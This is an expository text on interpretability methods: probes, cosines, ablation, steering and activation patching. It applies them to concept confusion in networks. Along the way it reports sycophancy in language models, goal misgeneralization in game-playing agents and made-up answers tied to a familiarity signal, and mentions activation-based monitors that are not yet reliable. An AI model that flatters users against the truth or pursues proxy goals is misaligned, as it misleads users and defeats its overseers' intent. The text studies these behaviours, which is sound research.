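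Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable. A description that mentioned number in the coin task might reflect information in the activations, or the copy that wrote it might have made a plausible guess from what it learned about what people usually say about rows of coins. Even an accurate description would not show whether the model used number in its answer.

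In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would concentrate on safety work with benefits expected within about 18 months. Fully explaining how a network works had proved difficult, while translating its activations into text was more tractable. The need for such tools is also growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less to check in its output. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translations, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

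## Has the network separated two related concepts?

A network that confuses number with length may have a single representation that mixes them, just as many of the children who sorted steel and aluminium blocks seemed to mix weight with density. To detect this, researchers have to look for both concepts at once. A probe for number alone would do well on most pictures even if the network had only the mixture, because the mixture rises whenever number or length does.

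Smith, Carey and Wiser asked whether a child ever uses each component separately and systematically. For a network, a researcher can fit one probe for number and another for length, using pictures in which the two vary independently, and test both probes on conflict items. If both succeed, the layer carries the two kinds of information separately. If both fail on conflict items but work elsewhere, the layer may hold only a mixture. Because the criteria for children concern use, the researcher also has to change one concept in the activations and check that behaviour that depends on the other stays the same.

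Many researchers also compare directions. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per activation. If adding coins to a row moves the point along **a**, and lengthening the row moves it along **b**, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A high cosine can wrongly suggest that the network has merged the two concepts.

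### Two concepts at a small angle

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Let *n* be 1 if the bottom row has more coins than the top row and −1 if it has fewer, and let *l* be 1 if the bottom row is longer and −1 if it is shorter. In one network, number moves the activations along (1, 0) and length moves them along (0.8, 0.6), so the two directions have a cosine of 0.8 and are only 37 degrees apart. In another network, number and length both move the activations along (1, 0).

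| Bottom row | Small angle | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| More coins, longer | (1.8, 0.6) | (2, 0) |
| Fewer coins, shorter | (−1.8, −0.6) | (−2, 0) |
| More coins, shorter | (0.2, −0.6) | (0, 0) |
| Fewer coins, longer | (−0.2, 0.6) | (0, 0) |

When the directions are the same, both conflict items produce identical activations, and no probe can tell them apart. When there is a small angle, two linear probes recover everything:

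*n* = *h*₁ − (4/3)*h*₂,  *l* = *h*₂ / 0.6.

For a shorter row with more coins, they give *n* = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and *l* = −1, which is right.

The weights of these two probes have a cosine of −0.8, but the directions in which the concepts move the activations have a cosine of +0.8. The number probe has to cancel out the effect of length, so its weights point away from the length probe's weights. A reported cosine therefore means little unless the reader knows which directions the researchers compared.

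The cosine also depends on the choice of pictures. Researchers often find a concept's direction by subtracting the average activations for pictures without the concept from the average for pictures with it. If the coins are always evenly spaced, more coins make a longer row, so the subtractions for number and length give the same direction. The cosine is then exactly 1, even if the network represents number and length at right angles. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes this problem in pictures of faces, where the directions for "beard" and "mustache" align because the two often occur together.

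Noise has the opposite effect, making two estimates of the same direction look different. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) allows for this in a study of emotions in a speech model. The researchers computed each emotion's direction from half of their ten speakers and compared it with directions from the other half. "Angry" had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with "surprise", so 0.60 was close to the highest value one could expect, though it looks moderate. "Sad" was much more distinct, and its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than with its nearest neighbour. When the researchers used the same speakers for every emotion, about a third of the apparent similarity came from the shared voices. *From Stories to Features* (2026) uses a similar check for 1,036 concepts, splitting the stories that define each one in half.

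Two models can also share a concept even when the cosine between their probes is low. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), researchers trained probes for an animal's sex on an image model before and after fine-tuning. The cosine between the two probes fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Fine-tuning might only have rotated the activations, so the researchers also tested each model's probe on the other model. They concluded that the representation had largely survived through most of the network and had changed mostly near the output.

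### Different kinds of agreement

Some of the most direct tests for separate concepts concern sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of truth. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two kinds of sycophancy. In one, a model corrects a user's false claim but gives in when the user objects. In the other, it abandons a neutral position and endorses the user's opinion. The researchers borrowed the idea of double dissociation from cognitive science, where the best evidence that two processes are distinct is that either can be impaired without the other.

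They trained a probe on each kind and tested it on both. In the table, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe, tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe, tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

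The two kinds of giving in, on facts and on opinions, were nearly the same in Gemma and fairly distinct in Llama. Adding the directions to the models' activations gave similar results. The separation in Llama was incomplete, because each direction also affected the other kind of giving in. The factual direction changed the rate of giving in on facts by 22 percentage points, and the opinion direction changed it by 11. The opinion direction changed the rate of giving in on opinions by 59 points, and the factual direction changed it by 19.

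Gemma's shared direction does not show that the model confuses two concepts. The model may have one sound concept of giving in to the user and separately represent whether the topic is a fact or an opinion. An adult's concept of "heavy" similarly covers both suitcases and telephones. A shared representation counts as an undifferentiated concept only if the learner makes mistakes when the two components require different answers, and this experiment did not test such cases.

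Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used data better suited to this question in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They compared a model agreeing with a user's correct claim and agreeing with an incorrect one. They included only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view. The reply can be the same in both cases because the model just repeats the user's answer.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. A researcher who examined only layer 5 would conclude that the model represents agreement in general, and would miss the two distinct representations at layer 25.

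The model could also use them separately. Averaged across layers, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed how often the model agreed with false claims by 16.6 percentage points, and changed the other two behaviours, genuine agreement and praise, by at most 1.0 point each. On harder questions, where the researchers did not check that the model knew the answer, the targeted behaviour still changed 4.5 times as much as the others.

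But the two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true. The later layers may represent truth alongside agreement, without a further concept of sycophancy. The network would still have separated two concepts, though not quite the two the researchers name.

### Why a network might start with one concept

The gap between layers 5 and 25 arises within a single pass through a trained network. Concepts can also separate during training, and *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) works out when this happens in a very simple network. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. It has one hidden layer, and its units only multiply and add.

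Take two of their items and three properties:

| | Can move | Can fly | Can swim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table is the sum of two patterns. The shared pattern is the average of the two animals, (1, ½, ½), and the difference pattern is (0, ½, −½), by which the canary and salmon differ from that average in opposite directions. A pattern's strength, *s*, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The shared pattern has entries of 1, ½ and ½ for each animal, so its strength is √3, or about 1.73. The difference pattern has four nonzero entries, each ½ or −½, so its strength is 1.

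Saxe and colleagues show that the amount of a pattern that the network has learned at time *t* is

*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀).

Here *a*₀ is a small starting value and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The curve stays almost flat, then climbs steeply and levels off at *s*. The time this takes is roughly

*t* ≈ (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀),

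so a pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn.

With a starting value of one millionth, the formula gives these results for the canary and salmon:

| Time (in units of τ) | Shared pattern learned | Difference learned | Prediction that canary can fly | Prediction that salmon can fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 38% | 0% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 95% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
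| 6 | 100% | 14% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 100% | 55% | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At time 5, the network has learned that both animals move, but it treats them as almost the same animal, with intermediate values for both flying and swimming. Its output for "salmon can fly" has risen from 0 to 0.46, although every example contradicted it. The error then disappears as the network learns to distinguish the two animals. Saxe and colleagues compare this to false beliefs that children could not have learned from experience, such as that worms have bones.

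The same thing happens with broader categories. Suppose we add an oak, which has roots and bark, and a rose, which has roots and petals. The patterns that distinguish animals from plants also have a strength of √3, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates canaries from salmon.

The hidden layer is essential for this. A pattern has to pass through two sets of weights, and each set learns slowly while the other is weak, as in the balance-scale network. Without a hidden layer, the amount learned from a starting value of zero is

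*b*(*t*) = *s*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)),

so both patterns reach the same percentage at the same time. Such a network never predicts that salmon can fly.

The stage at time 5 resembles an undifferentiated concept, except that the children with mixed patterns wavered between weight and density, while this network consistently gives something close to the average. A probe could still tell its two animals apart. With suitably chosen axes, their hidden activations are (0.91, 0.10) for the canary and (0.91, −0.10) for the salmon. Without noise, the sign of the second number identifies the animal perfectly, but the difference hardly affects the output. A concept can therefore be separable in a network's activations well before it is separate in its behaviour.

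How sharply the stages divide depends on the starting weights. If the starting value is a thousandth instead of a millionth, the network has learned 29% of the difference by the time it has learned 95% of the shared pattern. The formula also assumes that, from the start, the patterns develop independently of each other. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* notes that this is false in most real situations, although networks with small starting weights quickly come close to meeting the assumption. The theory also predicts that networks learn patterns in order of strength, not breadth. Broad distinctions usually have the stronger patterns, but Saxe and colleagues also construct data in which finer ones do.

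### Splitting and merging in language models

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) extend this theory to models that predict the next word in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. They find that, under simplifying assumptions, these models are fastest to learn the strongest patterns linking contexts to the words that follow them.

In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) directly observed a stage at which related categories were merged. They trained 100 very small language models on an artificial language with four main categories of 40 words each. One category, Q, had four subcategories of ten words, and the preceding words always determined which of these could come next. After 15,000 training steps, one model ranked all 40 Q words above every other word but mixed the four subcategories together.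 It assigned higher probabilities to some combinations that never occurred in training than to some that did. On average across the 100 models, the broad categories emerged first, then the intermediate ones, then the finest.

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, a more realistic language model with an architecture from 2019. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) found that the model learned how a class of words behaves in a construction before it learned how individual words do.

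Other measurements show the reverse order. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked features during pretraining and found a shift from features for particular tokens to detectors of abstract grammatical roles. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), features that responded to both English and Japanese were common early on, but mostly for random words. Separate English and Japanese features then became more common, and later the model developed features for meanings that the two languages share. This resembles what Carey calls coalescence, where a learner joins two concepts into one.

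These results may not conflict, because the methods measure different things. A model can predict the right class of word without representing that class as a single internal feature. A feature that appears late in an autoencoder may earlier have been spread over several others.

### Improbable, impossible and paradoxical

Young children have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction and two others in language models. Chilling a drink with ice, for example, is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible and with yesterday inconceivable. For each pair of categories, the researchers averaged the differences between the activations for matching sentences and used the resulting direction to classify new sentences.

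OLMo-2-7B, a model whose developers released copies from throughout its training, first separated inconceivable sentences from the rest. It then separated probable sentences from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The same order appeared from early to late layers and from small to large models.

A model's activations can contain a distinction that its word probabilities don't show. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance, giving higher probabilities to impossible sentences than to improbable ones. In one example, the impossible sentence had a car getting a parking ticket from a brake, and the improbable one had it getting the ticket from an explorer. Lepori and colleagues' directions were generally more reliable than word probabilities.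 Using these directions in Gemma 2 9B, they estimated a 9% chance that people would call cleaning a cloud possible, compared with 57% using the model's word probabilities. In fact, 5% of people called it possible. The models seem to have separated the concepts, but relatedness between words can outweigh the distinction when they predict text. This doesn't show that the models misapply a concept, though, because giving a sentence a high probability is not the same as judging the event possible.

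In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to label 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. An underdetermined statement raises a real conceptual question without a contradiction. Lee started from 17 classic cases, such as "This sentence is false" and a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and added three rewordings and a similar but coherent statement for each.

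The model gave the expected label for 47 statements, or 55%. Its most common error was to answer "paradox", which it did 58 times:

| Expected label | Statements | Called "paradox" |
|---|---|---|
| Paradox | 32 | 31 |
| Contradiction | 24 | 12 |
| Underdetermined | 12 | 7 |
| Coherent | 17 | 8 |

Lee then trained linear probes to separate coherent statements from the rest. Lee kept all versions of a case on the same side of the split between training and test data, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a case it had already seen. Balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, rose from 50% at the input to 79% at layer 18. Classifiers that used only the words, characters or length of the statements reached at most 54%.

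A sparse autoencoder at layer 12 provided candidate features for the separate labels. One was active on 9% of the paradoxes (only about three statements) and on nothing else. Lee used the same 85 statements to select the features and to show their activity, and calls them candidates rather than detectors of a concept.

It is unclear whether these errors come from an undifferentiated concept. If the model had completely merged contradiction with paradox, it should have called both "paradox" about equally often, but it did so for 97% of paradoxes and 50% of contradictions. However, the model may have learned to associate the famous paradoxes with the word, and the statements come from only eight paradoxes and six contradictions. The probes can't settle the question because they tested only for coherence. Lee thinks the model may represent a broad sense that something is wrong more readily than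 what is wrong, which would fit an undifferentiated concept. But the model may also use "paradox" for anything puzzling, as people often do.

The evidence is slightly better that the model failed to use information it had when judging coherence itself. Its answers had a balanced accuracy of 67% when scored only on whether they called a statement coherent, compared with 79% for the best probe. But Lee picked the best probe from 35 depths and wrote every coherent statement as a control, so the probe may have detected some other difference in the writing.

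A more direct test would be to train a probe to separate contradictions from paradoxes and try it on cases it had not seen. If the probe succeeded on statements with closely matched wording, the model would contain the information needed to tell the two apart, but its answers would not reflect it. If the probe failed, but the same method worked on another model that labels the statements correctly, it would be more likely that the first model has a single concept for both. Lee did not alter any activations, so the study does not show whether the signal for coherence affects the model's answers.

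## Changing activations to find which concept drives an error

To test whether Gemma's answers depend on the coherence signal that Lee's probes detected, a researcher would have to change the activations while the model runs and see whether the answers change.

### Removing, adding and copying

The vision-language model that compares two rows of coins has one activation for length and a weaker one for number. In one picture, the bottom row is shorter but has more coins, and the activations are *h* = (−2, 0.5).

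To remove a concept, the researcher finds its direction *u*, scaled to a length of 1, measures how far the activations extend along it, and subtracts that part:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*,  where *h* · *u* = *h*₁*u*₁ + *h*₂*u*₂ + …

For length, *u* is (1, 0), so *h* · *u* = −2 and the new activations are (0, 0.5). Researchers call this ablation, a word they also use for switching off a neuron or a larger component.

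Adding a concept, or steering, means adding some multiple α of a direction *v*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

With *v* = (0, 1) for number and α = 2, the activations become (−2, 2.5).

Copying, or activation patching, uses a second picture. The researcher saves the network's activations for that picture, *h*ᴮ, and inserts them while the network processes the original one. She can replace a whole layer, so that *h*′ = *h*ᴮ, or only the part along one direction:

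*h*′ = *h* + ((*h*ᴮ − *h*) · *u*)*u*.

If the other picture has a longer bottom row, copying only the length gives (2, 0.5).

The later layers determine what happens next. Suppose one network adds the two activations to get its score, while another uses only length. A positive score means "the bottom row has more", which is the right answer here.

| Intervention | Activations | Score if the network adds both | Score if it reads only length |
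|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 0.5) | −1.5 (wrong) | −2 (wrong) |
| Remove length | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 (right) | 0 (no answer) |
| Add number | (−2, 2.5) | 0.5 (right) | −2 (wrong) |
| Copy length from a longer row | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 (right) | 2 (right) |
| Copy number from a row with fewer coins | (−2, −0.5) | −2.5 (wrong) | −2 (wrong) |

Both networks start with the same wrong answer, and a probe would find number in both. Removing length shows that number was already affecting one network's score but was outweighed by length. Copying length makes both networks right for the wrong reason, so a corrected answer alone doesn't show that a network has started to use number.

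*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that combined removing one concept with adding another. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used a representation of the state to find the capital, rather than just memorising that Dallas goes with Austin.

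### What each result would mean

The three diagnoses predict different results for the coin task.

| Intervention | Number is absent | Length is misapplied | Number and length are merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove length | Answers to conflict items become guesses | Answers begin to follow number | Judgements of number get worse too |
| Add number | There is no number direction to add | Answers about number change, but not those about length | Both kinds of answer change |
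| Copy from a picture that differs only in number | Nothing changes | Answers shift towards the other picture's number | Answers about length shift too |

The predictions for a misapplied concept assume that number has some influence on the comparison. Number has no influence in the network that uses only length, so the researcher should also try a different task, such as asking how many coins are in one row. If removing number from the activations ruins the counting, the network has the concept but fails to apply it when comparing rows.

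Combining an intervention with a probe gives four possible results:

| | Changing the concept changes answers | Changing it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **A probe finds it** | The network uses the concept here. If it still errs, a substitute may outweigh it, or a later step may fail. | The concept is misapplied if the network uses it in another task. Otherwise the information may be a by-product. |
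| **A probe does not find it** | The concept is present in a form or place that the probe missed. | The concept may be absent. If the network uses a mixture of number and length, it may be undifferentiated. |

A researcher can change a concept inside a network even when no probe can find it. For number, the researcher takes two pictures that differ only in how many objects they show and copies all of a layer's activations from one picture's run into the other's. This does not require knowing how the layer represents number. If the answer changes, the layer carries information about number that the network uses.

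### Information that BERT holds but hardly uses

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Amnesic Probing* that a network can hold information without using it. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from BERT's final activations and removed the directions the probe used. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until a new probe could do little better than always naming the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the remaining activations.

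BERT normally got 94% of the words right in this test. The table gives the results in percent, along with a control in which the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words right after removal | Words right, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
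| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes detected phrase boundaries about as well as some of the other properties, but removing the boundary information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than the random control.

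The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, and removing the same number of random directions hurt accuracy almost as much. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its word-prediction layer. This restored most of the accuracy for parts of speech but raised it to only 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal must have destroyed other information too.

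In this test, the input included the word BERT had to predict, unlike in its training. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly in the task it was trained on. Elazar and colleagues point out that it may also have finished using them in earlier layers.

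### Is 9.11 bigger than 9.8?

In October 2024, the AI research lab Transluce used its inspection tool, Monitor, to study a well-known error. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, often answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Transluce found that neurons associated with Bible verses and dates were active when the model made this error, and that suppressing them reduced the error.

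The error in comparing 9.8 with 9.11 looks like a misapplied concept. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September, so a model that uses verse or date order would choose 9.11. The model chose the larger decimal more often after the verse and date concepts were suppressed, so it could presumably already compare decimals to some extent. But there are only two possible answers, so anything that weakens a preference for 9.11 will raise the score. A good control would use pairs such as 9.2 and 9.4, where decimal order and verse or date order give the same answer. The model should still get these right after the suppression.

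Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, later studied the same error in the same model but did not test the neurons for verses and dates, so this was not a replication. Sandoval found that the error depended on the prompt's layout. The model was wrong every time in a question-and-answer layout, wrong 95% of the time in the usual chat layout, and right every time in a simpler layout.

Sandoval then copied activations from the simple layout into the question-and-answer layout. Copying whole layers made the model write strings of slashes and code fragments. Copying only the output of the attention part of layer 10, which moves information between positions in the text, corrected the answer. Copying that output in the other direction produced the error in the simple layout. Sandoval also tried to steer eight neurons that were more active in the chat layout towards their values in the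 simple one, but this did not help.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the model was set to always choose its most probable next token, so repeating a prompt adds almost nothing. An appendix also contradicts the rest of the paper by giving the question-and-answer layout as the one that worked. Only two of the five pairs of decimals produced the error, and the copying corrected only one of those.

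However, the model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25 in both layouts. These results are a problem for the explanation in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), which is that models receive 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and then compare 11 with 9 or 8. A model that did this consistently would also choose 8.12, 7.85 and 3.25. The explanation from Bible verses has a similar problem, because 8:12 also comes after 8:7. Something more specific to 9.11, such as the fame of the date, may matter, but the model also failed on 10.9 and 10.11 in the question-and-answer layout.

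Other evidence also suggests that language models represent the size of numbers better than their answers show. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) studied comparisons between numbers in different notations, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². Linear probes could identify the larger number from the activations of models with seven or eight billion parameters, but the models were poor at stating which was larger. Training most of the models to make this information clearer in their activations also improved their answers. This suggests that the answers depend on the information, but the evidence is less direct than an intervention on the activations would give, because the training changed the models themselves. Sandoval, by contrast, cites evidence from Levy and Geva that language models represent numbers digit by digit rather than by value.

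The error also appears in later work, but the claim that Bible verses play a role in it still seems to depend on Transluce's demonstration. The model answers similar pairs correctly, so it is unlikely to lack a concept of decimal size.

### The cheese and the coin

Interventions can also show which goal an agent is pursuing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in simple video games and then moved the object that had earned them a reward. One agent had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. Another had learned to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, in a game called CoinRun. When the cheese or the coin was moved, the agents often went to the old location. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent still acts skilfully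 but pursues the wrong goal.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of one of the maze agents. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five block of squares in the corner. They tested the agent in about 5,200 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71% of them, and did so more often when the cheese was close.

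About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16, each covering the whole maze. The researchers found 11 grids that were active near the cheese. To test whether the agent used them, they replaced these grids with the same ones from other mazes. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. The grids must carry some other information too, or the second figure would be close to zero.

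Raising just one of the network's 32,768 activations at this point often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it:

*c* = *h*(with cheese) − *h*(without cheese).

Subtracting *c* from the activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it made no difference. So this agent represents the cheese and uses that representation, even though it sometimes goes to the corner instead. Its failures resemble a misapplied concept, in which the agent follows location instead of the cheese.

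The CoinRun agent may be different. It had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest at the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

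*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the agent's failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline that allowed for picking it up by accident. The agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

A network that ignores the coin may still represent it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for indirect evidence by training a second system to decide when the agent should ask an expert for its next move. A version that received the game's images asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. A version that received only the activations from the agent's second-to-last layer asked 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4%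 without it, seemingly responding to ledges rather than the coin.

Trinh and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The second system was rewarded for getting the agent to the coin, not for detecting it. Asking for help at ledges worked very well, so the system had little reason to learn a fainter signal. The second-to-last layer also doesn't show what earlier layers contain. It would be better to train a probe to detect the coin at every layer, then copy activations between levels that differ only in the coin's position.

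Both agents follow a proxy, then, but only the maze agent has been shown to have the intended goal as well. This may have less to do with the games than with the training. The maze agent needed to see the cheese to find it within its block of 25 squares, whereas the coin was always beside the end wall. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. Shah and colleagues found that varying its position within the last fifth of the level was enough for their agent to find it anywhere. (Why training favours such proxies is a separate question.)

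### Familiar names and invented answers

Lindsey and colleagues attribute some of the facts that language models make up to a similar cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a mechanism that makes it decline to answer by default. When a question concerns a familiar person or thing, a "known entity" signal suppresses this mechanism and lets the model answer. If the signal comes on for a familiar name but the model lacks the requested fact, the model may make one up.

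Interventions on other language models support the idea that recognition controls refusal. Adding one direction to their activations made them invent details about unfamiliar people and things they would otherwise have declined to discuss, and adding another made them refuse questions about familiar ones. The directions came from models without chat training but also worked in the chat versions, so chat training may have reused an existing signal.

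Here the target concept is whether the model can answer the question, and the substitute is whether the name is familiar. These interventions show that familiarity affects whether the model declines, but not whether the model also represents the target. Researchers could test for the target with conflict items: questions on obscure facts about famous people, and questions about unknown people whose details appear in the prompt. If a probe could identify which questions the model can answer, and copying that signal changed whether it declined, familiarity would be a misapplied concept. If the model had only a single signal for the target and the substitute, the concept would be undifferentiated.

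Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successful cases. Their account therefore shows one way Claude can invent an answer, but not how often this happens.

### Irrelevant details in physics problems

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, used far more controls. They wrote 155 sets of four physics problems. The problems in each set differ only in a detail that cannot affect the answer, and a computer algebra system checked that the answer stays the same. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the laboratory's floor area.

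Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, correctly answered 36 joules in all four versions. But when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres, the probability it gave this answer fell to just over a third of its earlier value. The researchers measure the largest such fall in a set as

*S* = max [log *p*(answer | first version) − log *p*(answer | other version)].

A model unaffected by the detail would have *S* = 0. The researchers set a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a fall in probability of about 40%. Qwen reached it in 50% of 140 sets, compared with 23% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The largest effects occurred when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. Copying the irrelevant number cannot explain all of them, because an irrelevant temperature of 18 °C lowered Qwen's confidence in a correct answer of 18 newtons.

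A linear probe on Qwen's activations predicted which sets would be affected, scoring 0.76 where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that used only the uncertainty of Qwen's next word scored 0.73, and the gap between the two scores could easily be due to chance. The probe may therefore have detected general uncertainty rather than anything specific to irrelevant details.

The intervention was more revealing. Layer 16 has several attention heads, parts that move information between words in parallel. Mishra and colleagues switched off four of them in 20 strongly affected sets and computed the recovery,

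*R* = (*S*before − *S*after) / *S*before,

which is 1 if the effect disappears. The average was 1.87, nearly all of it due to a single head. Random changes of the same size gave 0.02, and accuracy on 40 other sets hardly changed, at 71.3% compared with 70.0% before. These controls make it unlikely that the researchers had simply damaged the model.

A recovery of 1.87 means that *S* changed to about −0.87 times its original value, which contradicts the paper's claim that switching off the heads cancels the sensitivity. The irrelevant detail had made Qwen less confident, and now it made Qwen more confident by nearly as much. The paper also gives an average recovery of 0.97, which hides this reversal because it counts every recovery above 1 as exactly 1. The head clearly affects how the detail influences the answer, but switching it off did not remove that influence.

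Adding the probe's direction to unaffected sets made Qwen more sensitive, but only 37% of them crossed the threshold, even at twice the normal strength. The same approach had no reliable effect in Llama or in a larger reasoning model from DeepSeek. Qwen's correct answers suggest that it often has the relevant physics but that irrelevant numbers interfere with it. In this respect, Qwen is more like the network that added number and length than a network with no concept of number.

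### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can produce activations that never occur naturally, and the network may then fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. Sandoval's strings of slashes are an obvious case, but a slight drop in accuracy could have the same cause. Copying between closely matched inputs reduces the risk, because each part of the copied activations at least comes from normal processing. Researchers can also measure the damage with a control, as the maze study did by copying grids from mazes with the cheese in the same place.

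Removing a random direction can be a weak control, because a network's activations usually vary far more in some directions than in others, and removing a random one may disturb very little. Mishra and colleagues therefore also copied activations from problems in which an irrelevant detail did not affect Qwen's confidence. This gave a recovery of 0.59, about a third of the main head's effect, so much but not all of that effect was specific to the affected problems.

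The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network doesn't use a concept because removing it has no effect, when another part of the network may carry the same information. Mini and colleagues found that changing all 11 cheese grids redirected the agent slightly better than changing one, and that moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a direct association between Dallas and Austin as well as a two-step route through Texas. It normally uses both, but it might have answered "Austin" without the Texas step.

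Researchers can look for such backups by removing the concept from several places at once, or by copying larger parts of the network until the answer changes. Neither method can prove that a concept plays no role, because researchers may have missed a pathway. Removing more of the network also makes accidental damage more likely.

Adding a concept raises a different problem, since it can produce behaviour the network would never show by itself. Mini and colleagues made a vector for the top right corner of the maze. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. The vector's effect on the agent's route therefore does not show that the agent normally relied on it.

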